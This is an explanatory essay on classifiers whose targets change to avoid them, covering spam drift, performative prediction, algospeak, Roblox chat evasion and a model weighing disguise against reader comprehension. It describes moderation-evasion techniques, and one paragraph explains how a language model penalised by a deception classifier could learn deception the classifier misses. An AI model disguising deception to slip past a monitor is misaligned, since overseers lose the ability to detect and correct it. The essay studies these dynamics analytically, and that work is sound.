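# Classifiers whose targets change to avoid them

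## What does it mean for a concept to change in response to its classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, social media companies use them to find posts that promote self-harm, and AI developers use them to check language model output for dangerous instructions or signs of deception. Usually the provider then deletes the spam, the company hides the post, or the developer blocks the output, which gives whoever wrote the text a reason to write it differently next time. If they do, the content the classifier was built to find is still there, but it no longer looks like the examples the classifier's developers collected.

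### Learning from examples

Developers usually build a classifier from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. People label each example "spam" or "not spam", say, and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until its output agrees with the labels as often as possible. The classifier works on features, which are measurable properties of an example, such as the words in a message or the number of links. A naive Bayes filter, one of the simplest kinds, counts how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail, turns each pair of counts into a weight, and adds up the weights of the words in a new message. If the total passes a threshold, the message goes to the spam folder.

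Such a filter can fail in two ways. A false positive is an ordinary message that the filter marks as spam, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. The two errors are seldom equally harmful. Fawcett pointed out in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that a false negative causes slight irritation, while a false positive can destroy an important message without a trace, so a filter's overall accuracy is a misleading measure of its worth. For a classifier that looks for self-harm promotion, false negatives may well be the more harmful error.

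A weight computed from last year's mail is right this year only if words still turn up in spam and in ordinary mail at roughly the same rates. Statisticians describe this as assuming that the training examples and the later ones come from the same distribution. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early attempt to model spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer, notes that this also assumes the process generating the data does not depend on what the data analyst does.

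### Drift and response

Data change for many reasons, and the general name for this is concept drift. Fawcett gives examples from spam. Words such as "nigeria" and "assistance" were weak predictors of spam until the Nigerian money scam spread. In April 2003 many messages advertised "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards, but soon afterwards few of the words peculiar to that campaign still predicted spam well. The word "christmas" becomes much more common late in the year. The share of mail that is spam also changes, and for one user it ranged from 32% to 90% on different days of a single month.

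None of that had to do with filters, but Fawcett also describes spammers who broke up a drug's name as "v.ia.g.ra", or who put invisible formatting code inside words, so that a reader saw the word but a simple filter did not match it. This kind of change is called adversarial drift, and *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) lists three features of it: only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the classifier in use, and the change is meant to make that classifier fail.

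A rough test of whether a change is a response to spam filters is to imagine that everyone switched their filters off. Christmas vocabulary would still peak in December, but spammers would have little reason to keep writing "v.ia.g.ra".

Learning methods that tracked drift already existed in 2004. Dalvi and colleagues objected that these methods let the data change over time but "do not allow this change to be a function of the classifier itself". Such a learner treats a spammer's new spelling the same way it treats Christmas vocabulary, as an outside change that newer data will reveal. Its model leaves out its own next update, which is what the spammer will react to.

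### Writing the response down: D(θ)

To reason about this we need a notation in which the data depend on the classifier. Perdomo and colleagues supplied one in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Write θ for the classifier's parameters. Then D(θ), the distribution map, is the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys the classifier with those parameters. In full,

D : Θ → Δ(X × Y),

where Θ is the set of possible parameter settings, X the set of possible features, Y the set of possible labels, and Δ(X × Y) the set of all probability distributions over pairs of features and labels. So D takes in a classifier and returns a whole population of examples, each with its true label. If θ penalises the plain name of a drug, D(θ) contains broken spellings. If some other setting θ′ penalises links, D(θ′) might contain phone numbers instead.

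A classifier's risk is its average loss, for instance its error rate, on some distribution. Before launch, developers measure Risk(θ, D₀), where D₀ is the distribution of the data they already have. After launch, users face Risk(θ, D(θ)). The two risks will be about the same for a program that classifies clouds, but they may differ for a spam filter.

How strongly the data respond also has a measure. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the 2020 paper, call the map ε-sensitive if

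W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every θ and θ′,

where W is a standard distance between distributions. In words, ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the parameters. At ε = 0 the data ignore the classifier altogether, and we are back in ordinary machine learning.

D(θ) isolates one cause of change, the deployed model, and leaves out others such as fashions and seasons. It involves no assumption about why the data respond or whether anyone means harm. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest road and thereby fills it with cars, though no driver is trying to fool the app. Adversarial drift is therefore only one kind of change that D(θ) can describe.

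In its basic form, the map always gives the same data for the same classifier, regardless of which classifiers came before. This is doubtful for language, since people who have learnt a code do not forget it when a company goes back to an older filter. Developers also observe D(θ) only for the classifiers they have deployed, so they have to guess or model the response to any other.

### The aim stays and the wording moves

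Suppose a seller emails an advertisement for pills to a million strangers. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes blocklists of spam sources, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email and calls it "an issue about consent, not content". By that definition, the message is spam however the seller words it. The target concept, which is what the filter is meant to recognise, is a mass mailing that the recipients did not agree to. The spelling, layout and choice of words are its surface form. The filter mostly has access to the surface form, which the seller can change while keeping the same aim, product and mailing list.

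In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 messages are spam. The drug's name, correctly spelled, appears in 200 of the spam messages and 2 of the ordinary ones, so a message with the name is spam 99% of the time and a message without it 38% of the time. When a filter starts blocking the name, the sellers switch to misspellings until only 10 of the 500 spam messages contain the correct spelling. A message without the correct spelling is then spam 50% of the time.

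Bayes' rule separates the parts:

P(spam | features) = P(features | spam) × P(spam) / P(features).

The sellers changed P(features | spam), the chance that a spam message has a given wording. They did not change P(spam), which was one half before and after, though in practice it varies for unrelated reasons. P(features | ordinary mail) also stayed the same. Dalvi and colleagues assume this in their model, where the adversary can alter malicious messages but innocent ones never change. Yet P(spam | features), which the filter estimates, has changed, so the filter's weights are out of date even though nobody has revised the meaning of "spam".

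### Disguise, improvement, departure and caution

The pill seller uses disguise, which changes the features but not the true label. Disguise has a manipulation cost, which may be effort, money or lost meaning. Dalvi and colleagues observe that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product.

People can also respond by becoming what the classifier is meant to select, or by ceasing to be what it penalises. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming, which changes the prediction but not the true label, from improvement, which changes both. In their example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants who learn of this contribute more. They have improved if contributing makes people better engineers, but they only look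 better if good engineers merely tend to contribute. The behaviour is the same in both cases, and data collected before the classifier existed may be consistent with either.

Miller and colleagues show that whether a classifier invites gaming does not depend only on whether its features cause the label. An exam score does not cause knowledge, but an exam still makes people study when studying is easier than cheating. In moderation, a user who stops sending threats has improved, while one who finds a new way to phrase them is gaming the classifier. Flagged messages can drop in either case, so a company that counts every drop as a success has not distinguished between the two.

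Many models assume from the start that responding to a classifier brings no real improvement. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) describe the responses assumed in classical models as "cosmetic". They object that coursework can make a student better prepared for university, and financial discipline can make a borrower more likely to repay. The cosmetic assumption looks about right for spam, but often doesn't for loans.

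People can also avoid a classifier by leaving, without changing at all. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) studies people who decide whether to apply based on the classifier that will screen them. On social media, the equivalent is moving to another site. After a mass ban on Reddit, 15.6% of the affected users abandoned the platform, according to *The Great Ban* (2024), which describes the exit of some of the most toxic users as displacing the problem, not solving it. Users may also move more than once. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) notes that QAnon followers went from Reddit to Voat and later from Voat to Poal. In the data of the platform they left, the share of harmful posts falls and the remaining posts look much as before. The platform benefits, but whether anyone else does depends on what happens on the new site.

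People who were never the target also change their wording. Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) report in *Among the New Words* that platforms publish no list of forbidden words, so people who post videos have to guess. They avoid the obvious terms and then related ones, such as any mention of race or mental health, and some do the same on sites that do not monitor text at all.

Students similarly change their writing to get past software that claims to detect AI writing. Huxiu's *大学生论文AI率检测* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes graduates who deliberately put faulty sentences into their theses because clear, orderly prose scored as machine-made. One of them scored 36.5%, with red marking on an abstract and a questionnaire that he had typed himself. He needed more than ten rounds of changes to lower the score to 1.3%. TechSpot's *Students are learning to write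 for AI detectors, not for humans* describes a student who had always done her own writing and began running drafts through AI tools only to check whether a detector would flag them.

This kind of caution breaks the assumption that innocent examples don't change in response to the classifier. Some spam filters treat stray punctuation inside a word as extra evidence of spam, which is sensible as long as only spammers write that way. Once many harmless people also use odd spellings to be safe, those spellings are much weaker evidence, and a classifier that still relies on them will produce false positives.

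### Does the concept itself ever change?

In most of the cases so far, the concept does not change, though the field's vocabulary can hide this. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses "covariate shift" for a change in the features alone, and "concept shift" for a change in the relation between features and outcomes. By that definition the pill seller causes concept shift, because a message without the drug's name is now more likely to be spam than before. But the concept in the everyday sense, meaning what counts as spam, has not changed.

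Sometimes the surface form changes meaning. "Unalive" is the best-known example of algospeak, which is wording altered to get past moderation software while remaining clear to human readers. The American Dialect Society named it Euphemism of the Year for 2021, defining it as a substitute for "suicide" or "kill" that avoids social media filters (Grammarphobia, 2024). In an interview on The 21st Show, the linguist Adam Aleksic traced it from a 2013 Spider-Man meme to a mental health community on TikTok whose members wanted to tell their stories and share resources. Young people now say it offline, where there is no filter to avoid, and CKPG Today's *Online, 'unalive' means death or suicide* found gamers using it for characters who come back to life a moment later. A classifier that had learnt to treat the word as a sign of self-harm would have been roughly right at first, but would later have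 mistakenly flagged video game chat.

Even here, the word's classification has changed but the definition of promoting self-harm has not. The definition itself changes when people revise what should count. Grammarphobia quotes a 2022 Instagram joke that rewrites Hamlet's question with "unalive" and complains about being told to get therapy. Whether a self-harm policy should cover such a joke is a policy decision that more data cannot settle. The people a classifier targets can also try to change the definition directly. In 2003, in *The Spam Definition and Legalization Game*, Spamhaus accused spammers of promoting a new meaning of "spam" to confuse lawmakers and make bulk mailing legal. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes that individual users disagree about what spam is and change their minds.

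The fix depends on which has changed. If only the surface form has changed, the old labels are still correct and the developers need new examples. If the definition has changed, some of the old labels are now wrong, and adding new examples to the old ones trains the classifier on two policies at once.

### Who or what responds

The standard theory models individuals. *Strategic ML*, a conference tutorial (Rosenfeld, 2024), describes them by what they want, what they know and what they can do. In the simplest model, each person acts alone, wants a favourable decision, knows the rule, and changes their features whenever the benefit exceeds the manipulation cost. Rosenfeld lists these as assumptions to relax, and the assumption that people act alone is plainly false for language.

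Communities share codes. One person invents a spelling and others copy it, so one person's effort serves everyone who uses it. A community can also keep up a disguise that no individual could, because a private code is useless without readers who know it. But the code has to reach members without reaching the moderators, which gets harder as the community grows.

The last kind of responder is an AI model in training. Suppose a developer rewards a language model for completing tasks and penalises it whenever a classifier marks its output as deceptive. Training strengthens any change in the model that raises its total reward. Less deception would raise it, and so would deception that the classifier misses. These are again improvement and disguise, but here nobody has to intend either, and the penalty alone does not favour one over the other.

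## How do people change their language when they think software is watching?

*Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (2016), by Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, studied the hashtags of Instagram users who treated eating disorders as a lifestyle rather than an illness. Instagram had blocked searches for some of these hashtags and put warnings in front of others. Strangers find each other's posts through hashtags, so a community that loses one must agree on a replacement to keep reaching new people.

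The researchers collected 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and identified 17 tags that Instagram had moderated. They searched the posts for tags with similar spellings and removed unrelated words by hand. They found 672 variants, about 40 per moderated tag, and the variants became more elaborate over the years. Posts with variant tags got 15-30% more engagement than posts with the original tags and referred to self-harm more often.

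The study had no control group, so it cannot show that moderation made the community stronger. Zhao (2026) comes close to that conclusion when summarising the study in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, writing that the communities which adopted such variants "grew even stronger". People also misspell hashtags by accident, for fun, or because the obvious tag is crowded. Without a count of variants for similar tags that Instagram left alone, nobody can tell how many of the 672 would have appeared anyway.

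Another problem with the engagement figure is that the people using the variants were often not the people who had used the original tags. If only the most committed members learned the new spellings, posts under those spellings would attract more engagement even if moderation had changed nobody's commitment. The study does show that the community kept posting, under names that a list of 17 words would not match.

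### The creators' own reasons

Klug, Steen and Yurechko interviewed 19 TikTok creators in the summer of 2022 for *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (2023). Most of the creators were American, and each had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. The researchers found them by searching TikTok for 70 known examples of algospeak, and messaged 198 people to get the 19 interviews. Since everyone they interviewed already altered words, the interviews can help explain why people do it but not how common it is.

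Most of the creators had received violation notices for videos they considered harmless. One who made educational videos about sexual assault wrote out the word "harassment" in a video, and TikTok removed it as harassment but left up videos in which the word was partly censored. A queer creator who used a slur in its reclaimed sense had posts removed as hate speech. Others had made videos about sex education, race or books with murders in them.

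By their own account, these people were false positives, and they changed the wording or spelling they thought was causing the error. They had as much reason to do so as people the classifier rightly blocks, so odd spellings are only weak evidence of bad intent.

The creators learnt what to avoid by trial and error, by reading TikTok's guidelines and by copying each other. Many said that altering words had saved them a lot of trouble, but this is weak evidence that the alterations worked. A creator who censors a word and sees the video stay up doesn't find out whether it would have stayed up with the word left in. Many creators also described TikTok's moderation as random, and if it is, some of those videos would have stayed up anyway.

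Three of the 19 creators doubted that there was much to evade. They suspected that others were blaming shadowbanning, in which a platform hides someone's posts without telling them, for videos that had simply done badly. One called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". The Star's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) points out that a creator whose post fails cannot know whether a word set off the algorithm or the video was just bad.

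### Counting altered words in film recaps

Interviews cannot show how often people alter words, so Zhao counted altered words in Chinese "movie-recap" videos, in which a narrator retells the plot of a film and the creator adds captions. These videos contain a lot of text, crime and violence. The narrator usually says the plain word while the caption shows an altered one.

Zhao downloaded 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with a much larger audience there. Software extracted the captions from the screen, a language model proposed altered words and their likely originals, and Zhao checked each proposal by hand. The resulting dictionary has 2,067 altered terms and covers only one technique, replacing Chinese characters with Latin letters that indicate their pronunciation. Creators also split words,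 skip them, or use emojis and euphemisms, so the true amount of alteration is higher than the study's figures.

About 80% of the channels altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Zhao also measured how often the dictionary's words on each topic were altered. Words about killing had the highest rate, at 5.5% of uses, followed by words about poison and drugs at 4.3% and weapons at 3.5%. The behaviour was concentrated, with about 30% of channels altering more than a tenth of the dictionary words they used.

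Most of these creators know the practice but use it unevenly, unlike the pill seller who replaces a blocked spelling everywhere. A classifier that looked only for plain words would still find most of the vocabulary, though perhaps not in the most cautious channels' videos.

### Rules that people imagine

Some of the changes are hard to explain as a response to any filter. China's advertising law bans absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first", and platforms enforce it against merchants. The film-recap creators were mostly not advertising anything, yet they disguised words like "first" and "most" about 10,000 times while retelling plots.

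Douyin has tried to correct the belief behind this. Its vice president said that the wording restrictions apply to e-commerce, not to ordinary users, and called it a rumour that people have to replace the word "money". Douyin also says that it can detect sensitive words after people alter them. If both statements are true, many creators are altering words that are already permitted, in ways that Douyin can detect. But Douyin's description of its own moderation is not independent evidence. Also, the videos came from YouTube, and Zhao could not verify which platform, if any, suppressed the words.

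Creators use commercial checkers that flag risky wording before they post. Zhao ran two of these on a random 5% of the captions, after restoring the altered words to their original form. Of the 171 words that creators had altered, the two checkers together flagged only 61. They also raised 947 and 3,116 flags on wording that creators had left alone. A checker's maker has a reason to flag too much, since users will blame the tool for a missed word but probably not for an unnecessary warning. Even so, the checkers' flags mostly don't match the creators' changes, though both are meant to avoid trouble with the same moderators.

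Zhao concludes that algospeak depends on what users believe about moderation, not on what platforms actually moderate. This requires changing the distribution map D(θ), which makes the data depend on the deployed classifier. If Zhao is right, what people write depends on their belief b about the classifier, and θ affects their writing only through b. If a company replaced its classifier without anybody noticing, people would write as before. A rumour could also change how thousands of people write while the classifier stays the same.

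A company that sees a new spelling spread after an update cannot assume that the update caused it. Switching off every filter would not bring back plain spelling straight away either, since people would first have to hear about the change and believe it. Altered captions also appear on platforms where the rule may never have applied. Creators who post one video to several platforms tend to write for the strictest one, so viewers on YouTube read captions that the creators probably altered for Douyin.

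Advertisements give a hint of what happens when a written rule and money are both involved. Some creators read out a sponsor's message in the middle of a recap. Zhao expected them to be more careful in these videos because they had more to lose, but their alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower than in videos without adverts. The estimate allows for caption length, for the channel's followers and likes, and for each channel's usual rate. For the 189 most frequently altered words the gap was 3.11 points. (The paper's text describes this second gap as an increase, but the coefficient in its regression table is negative.)

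The decrease did not apply to every kind of word. In videos with adverts, creators disguised drug words (2.6% against 5.4%) and police words (1.3% against 3.3%) less often than in other videos that the same channels posted on the same day. But they disguised superlatives, which the advertising law restricts, more often (3.0% against 2.2%). Creators with a sponsor may pay attention to the real rule and worry less about the rumoured ones, or sponsors may prefer captions people can read. Zhao does not explain the decrease, and the evidence is thin. Only 498 videos had adverts, a comparison of channels before and after their first advert found no change, and the paper gives two quite different overall rates for drug words, 4.25% and 10.71%.

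### Trying again in the next message

Players on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, have less need to guess what the chat filter blocks, because it replaces the blocked part of a message with hash signs. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded the chat window on public servers of four popular games and used software to extract the text. They collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked some or all of the text in 88,273 messages, or about 4%.

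The researchers first looked for harmful chat that the filter had missed. A language model sorted the messages in blocks of 50 and marked several thousand blocks as clearly unsafe. The researchers read 440 of these and confirmed that 322 were unsafe, including cases of grooming, harassment and threats. In a test on blocks that people had already labelled, the model missed more than a quarter of the unsafe ones, so the full recordings must contain more unsafe chat than it found.

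They then read 12,612 messages from 94 users, all of whom the filter had masked at least seven times, to see how players react to being blocked. The players respelled words, swapped letters for digits, used code words and rephrased sentences. Some tried one version after another to see what the filter would accept. The most common technique in the sample was to spread a message over several lines.

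A respelled insult is still an insult, so a filter that lets it through has mislabeled it. But when a player splits a request for a child's contact details into several messages, "safe" may be the correct label for each one. The violation exists only in the conversation, so a filter that reads one message at a time can't detect it, and training on more single messages would not help. Kaushik and colleagues recommend judging a window of conversation instead. They acknowledge that doing so for every player would be very expensive, and suggest reserving it for players whom the filter has often blocked.

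The researchers chose people who had repeatedly run into the filter, so the sample cannot show how common evasion is. They also had no comparison group. Children misspell words anyway, and the transcription software introduced errors, so a strange spelling is not always an attempt to avoid the filter. The recordings show only the filtered text, so the researchers had to infer what a masked message had said. But when a row of hash signs is followed immediately by a reworded version of what seems to be the same request, bad spelling is an unlikely explanation. At least one player also complained about the filter between attempts.

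### What remains after moderation

Most studies of altered language use posts that are still online, which can make disguised language look more common than it is. Suppose people write 100 abusive posts, 80 in plain words and 20 in disguise, and a filter removes 60 of the plain ones and none of the disguised ones. A researcher who then studies the remaining posts finds 20 of each and reports that half of all abuse is disguised, although only a fifth of the original posts were and nobody has changed how they write.

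Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, collected 620,045 posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. About 44% came from communities for otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women, and the rest from general gaming communities, for comparison. They used a language model to find toxic expressions in the otome posts. Of these expressions, 39.89% on Weibo and 22.77% on Reddit involved slang, abbreviation or substitution.

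Weibo users may well disguise their insults more than Reddit users do. However, the researchers left out posts that the platforms had marked as deleted or removed, so if Weibo deletes more plain insults than Reddit does, some of the difference would appear even if people on both sites wrote the same way. The two languages also offer different opportunities for wordplay, and fans use slang with each other for reasons unrelated to moderation. There is also an error in the other direction, because the count includes only expressions that the model recognised as toxic, and it is most likely to have missed the best disguises.

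The Roblox recordings have an advantage here because a masked message leaves a visible gap. A platform's own logs would be even better if they kept the full text of everything the filter removed.

### From spelling to words to gestures

In the TikTok interviews, creators said they began by changing letters in written words, mostly in captions and hashtags, because they thought TikTok mainly checked text. When a respelling seemed to stop working, they switched to a different word, and several said that new words lasted longer than new spellings. Some then used emojis or gestures instead of words, or whispered the sensitive part. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) also catalogues techniques on TikTok that combine writing, speech and images.

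A text classifier can learn a new spelling from a few examples and a new word with more effort, but it can't detect a meaning conveyed only by a hand movement, because that meaning is no longer in its input. Disguises that hide more from software also tend to be harder for readers to understand, and *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) sets out to analyse this trade-off.

How quickly people change their language seems to depend on the feedback they get. A Roblox player sees the hash signs and can try again in the next message. A TikTok creator may get a violation notice, or only a disappointing number of views, and has to compare results with other creators over many videos. On Instagram, the variants became more elaborate over years. These platforms differ in too many ways for this comparison to test that idea, and none of the studies measured how long a new form took to spread after a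 particular rule changed.

Sometimes people avoid a subject altogether instead of finding a new way to write about it. Zhao's dictionary contains hardly any terms for the most forbidden political subjects, probably because creators avoid those subjects completely. If so, the strictest rules produce the least algospeak, and a researcher who counted altered words would miss their effect. The Star also describes creators who avoid certain topics because they want to go viral.

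### Who bears the cost

Much of the burden falls on people who were never the target. A sex educator complained to Klug and colleagues about spending more time trying to "dodge this little community guidelines bot" than making useful videos. A few creators said their audiences found algospeak funny, but several said this did not make up for having to use it. The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun told Diana Yates of the University of Illinois News Bureau that TikTok's moderation disproportionately affects users who are already marginalised. In the interviews by Klug and colleagues, creators who talked about race, disability or being gay also believed that TikTok restricted them more than others. This belief is enough to make them change how they write, although it does not measure TikTok's error rates.

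Coded language may also harm readers who take it at face value. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Algorithmic Detection* (Agarwal and Falade, 2026), a study of climate discussions on Reddit. From 721,236 posts, Agarwal and Falade selected the 13,780 (1.9%) that scored at least 0.60 on a measure of evasiveness. A language model then rated how harmful these posts were. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of experts, with a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

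Agarwal and Falade distinguish between noticing a euphemism and noticing misused scientific jargon. They found that readers in general could do the first, though it did not lower the rated harm. The second took expertise and was associated with a 16.5% reduction in rated harm. They conclude that teaching users about euphemisms would help with posts that use them, while posts that misuse jargon need reviewers who know the subject. If they are right, non-experts are the most vulnerable to posts disguised in technical language.

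However, the study is about recognising coded language, not why people write it. A high evasiveness score does not show that the writer had a filter in mind, because people arguing about the climate have other reasons to prefer a euphemism or a scientific term, such as wanting to sound respectable or well informed. A language model supplied the harm ratings, so the 16.5% is a change in estimated harm, not in actual harm to readers.

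### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares how people's wording shifted after a rule change with how it shifted among similar people whose rule stayed the same. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell a response to moderation from slang that would have spread anyway.

Researchers have used the method, called difference-in-differences, to study other outcomes. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) examines a mass ban using 53 million comments by nearly 34,000 users, from seven months before the ban to seven months after. The method subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group over the same period. Anything that altered both groups equally, such as a new meme, cancels out. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without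 the ban.

Randomised experiments avoid that assumption. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning, 2026) reports two on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, each with 100,000 users. The first tested a filter that acted on comments after other users had reported them. It reduced views of offensive comments by only 12% and had no significant effect on eleven other measures. In the second, software scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them and kept offensive ones out of the newsfeed. This filter was far stronger, but people still visited, read and posted as much as before.

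This need not contradict the other evidence, because people can change their wording while posting the same amount. The filters also made posts less visible without deleting them, and writers may not have noticed. If people respond to the rule they think is in force, a filter that nobody notices should have little effect on how they write, whereas Roblox's hash signs should have a large one.

An experiment on wording would need a different design from Nextdoor's. It would be better to randomly assign whole communities that have little contact with each other, because if individuals were assigned, those under the old rule would pick up new spellings from those under the new one, and the difference between the groups would shrink. The platform would have to keep the text of blocked posts so that it could compare everything people wrote, not only the posts that got through. To separate the effect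 of enforcing a rule from the effect of believing it exists, the platform could enforce a rule without announcing it in some communities, announce it without enforcing it in others, do both in a third set and do neither in a fourth. Announcing a rule without enforcing it is deceptive, and an ethics board might reasonably object. A milder version would announce a real rule in every community but on different dates, and compare the communities that had heard about it with those that had not.

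## How far can a message be disguised before its readers lose it?

The more words of a caption a writer alters, the more readers they will lose, from a few when they alter one word to nearly all when they alter every word. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock present a small mathematical model of this, in which a writer weighs the readers lost against the chance of escaping the filter. They also test the model, using language models as both the readers and the filter.

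### Two falling curves

Let d be the level of alteration, for instance the number of words that the writer has replaced in a sentence. Understandability, U(d), is the share of the intended readers who still work out what the message means. Detectability, D(d), is the probability that the moderation software flags it. (This D has nothing to do with the distribution map D(θ).) Both are averages over the different ways of altering a message to the same degree, and both fall as d rises. The writer wants the software to miss the message and the readers to understand it, so the best level of alteration is the one that maximises

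U(d) × (1 − D(d)).

The researchers assume that each curve is logistic, an S-shape often used in the study of perception. For the readers,

U(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(α(d − β))),

where α is the slope and β is the midpoint, the level at which half of the readers have lost the meaning. They call the point where a message loses most of its readers the Majority Understandable Modulation.

The share of readers lost, 1 − U(d), is a manipulation cost. It is harder to avoid than the work of respelling words, which a spammer can automate, because automation doesn't help a stranger understand the result.

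### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Both curves have a slope of 1.5, and the readers' midpoint is 4. The table gives the writer's best choice against three detectors, each better than the last at detecting disguised messages.

| Detector's midpoint | Best level of alteration | Readers who understand | Messages the detector misses | Missed and understood | Missed and understood with no disguise |
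|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.25 | 75% | 75% | 57% | 2% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 5.5 | 4.75 | 25% | 25% | 6% | 0.03% |

The second detector reads disguised messages exactly as well as the audience does, yet disguise raises the writer's success rate from 0.2% to 25%. The writer still succeeds 6% of the time against the third detector, which reads disguised messages better than the audience does.

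When the slopes are equal, the best level of disguise is halfway between the two midpoints, and the writer's success depends only on the slope and the distance between the midpoints. The researchers say the best level typically lies just below the readers' threshold. With equal slopes, this is possible only if detection fails at a lower level of disguise than comprehension does.

The 25% also comes from multiplying two averages, which assumes that the readers' mistakes and the detector's mistakes are unrelated. Suppose that at level 4, half of the altered messages are clear to every reader and the other half to none. A detector that flags exactly the clear ones catches 50% of the messages, so the formula still gives 25%, but no reader sees a message they understand. A platform should therefore care about which messages its detector misses as well as how many.

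### What the readers already know

The readers' midpoint depends on who the readers are. The model uses Herbert Clark's idea of common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people in a conversation share. More common ground moves the readers' curve to the right, so they can follow a heavier disguise.

*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example from online restaurant reviews. "Newspaper eat" is nonsense in English, but it is the literal translation of *bao chi*, which can sound like *bu hao chi* ("not tasty") said quickly. A Mandarin speaker may get the joke at once, while the restaurant's owner and a translation program probably won't.

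In the worked example, a platform that raises its detector's midpoint from 2.5 to 4 cuts the writer's success from 57% to 25%. If the readers then learn the codes and their midpoint rises from 4 to 5.5, the writer's success returns to 57%.

A community with its own codes can disguise its messages more heavily than a pill seller who emails a million strangers, because the strangers share little with him beyond ordinary spelling. If the community also wants to recruit, it has to use lighter disguises so that outsiders can understand its messages.

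Moderators may lack the background too. For *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (2025), Mehta and Giunchiglia asked 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models to interpret expressions from a set of 100 that children use online. "Let him cook", for example, can be encouragement or mockery, depending on the conversation. Mehta and Giunchiglia report that the children understood the expressions better than the adults and software meant to protect them. Some of the expressions came from discussions with children of the same age, which gave the children in the study an advantage. Many were ordinary slang, so the study shows how background affects comprehension but provides little evidence about deliberate disguise.

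### Testing the curves on 700 sentences

To test their model, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly identified all 20 as misinformation and picked out the six words in each that mattered most to its classification. A researcher then altered these words one after another, starting with the most important, until about half of the sentence had changed. Applying seven strategies at five levels of alteration to each sentence produced 700 altered sentences. The strategies included respellings, abbreviations, emojis, paraphrases and code words, which are existing words used with a new meaning.

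Seven language models then acted as detectors by judging whether each sentence contained misinformation. They also stood in for readers by trying to restore the altered words, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

The paper gives the most detail on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It missed 80% of the misinformation when a sentence contained four code words. Respelling was much less effective. When the altered spelling was not a word, as when digits replace letters, GPT-4o-mini still caught more than 80% of the sentences at the highest level of alteration. The researchers expected this because substitutions such as 3 for "e" are so common that models recognize them easily.

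As code words were added, GPT-4o-mini's comprehension fell faster than its detection. Comprehension fell to half at about 0.85 code words per sentence, and detection at about 2.7. The model restored a single code word correctly only 40% of the time. The disguise therefore gained the writer little. With the fitted curves for comprehension, U(d), and detection, D(d), the highest value of U(d) × (1 − D(d)) is about 3%, compared with about 2% for the undisguised sentence.

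For code words, comprehension failed before detection with every combination of reader and detector models. The best of the seven readers reached its comprehension threshold at 1.17 substitutions, while the weakest detector did not reach its detection threshold until 1.67.

This was not true of every strategy. When a respelling turned a word into a different real word, detection failed before comprehension in four of the seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the other three, comprehension failed far earlier. The room for disguise depends on both the strategy and the reader, which a single threshold for "algospeak" would hide.

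### How much does the experiment prove?

No human read the sentences. The researchers acknowledge this and call the study a proof of concept, but it matters a great deal for the code words, which a researcher made up for the experiment and no community had ever used. Real code words usually spread among people who have seen them before or can ask someone what they mean. The threshold of 0.85 applies to a reader who has only the sentence to go on, and it may be far too low for a real writer's intended readers.

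The comprehension test was also strict, requiring 95% similarity to the original. A reader who takes a code word to mean "jab" when the original was "vaccine" has understood the message but may still fail. This would penalise code words and paraphrases more than respellings, which leave most of the letters in place.

The detection test included no harmless sentences, so a model that labelled every strange-looking sentence as misinformation would have scored perfectly. That model would be useless on a platform where innocent people also write strangely. The researchers noticed something similar with emojis, which the models sometimes flagged without being able to restore the words.

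The paper's reporting adds some uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini's detection threshold for code words is 2.71 in one table and 3.70 in another, and the higher figure would leave the writer even less room. The paper defines the threshold by comprehension in the text but by detection in the caption of its main figure. Two of the models, from Mistral and Alibaba, have identical comprehension thresholds for five of the seven strategies, which would be surprising if the results were independent.

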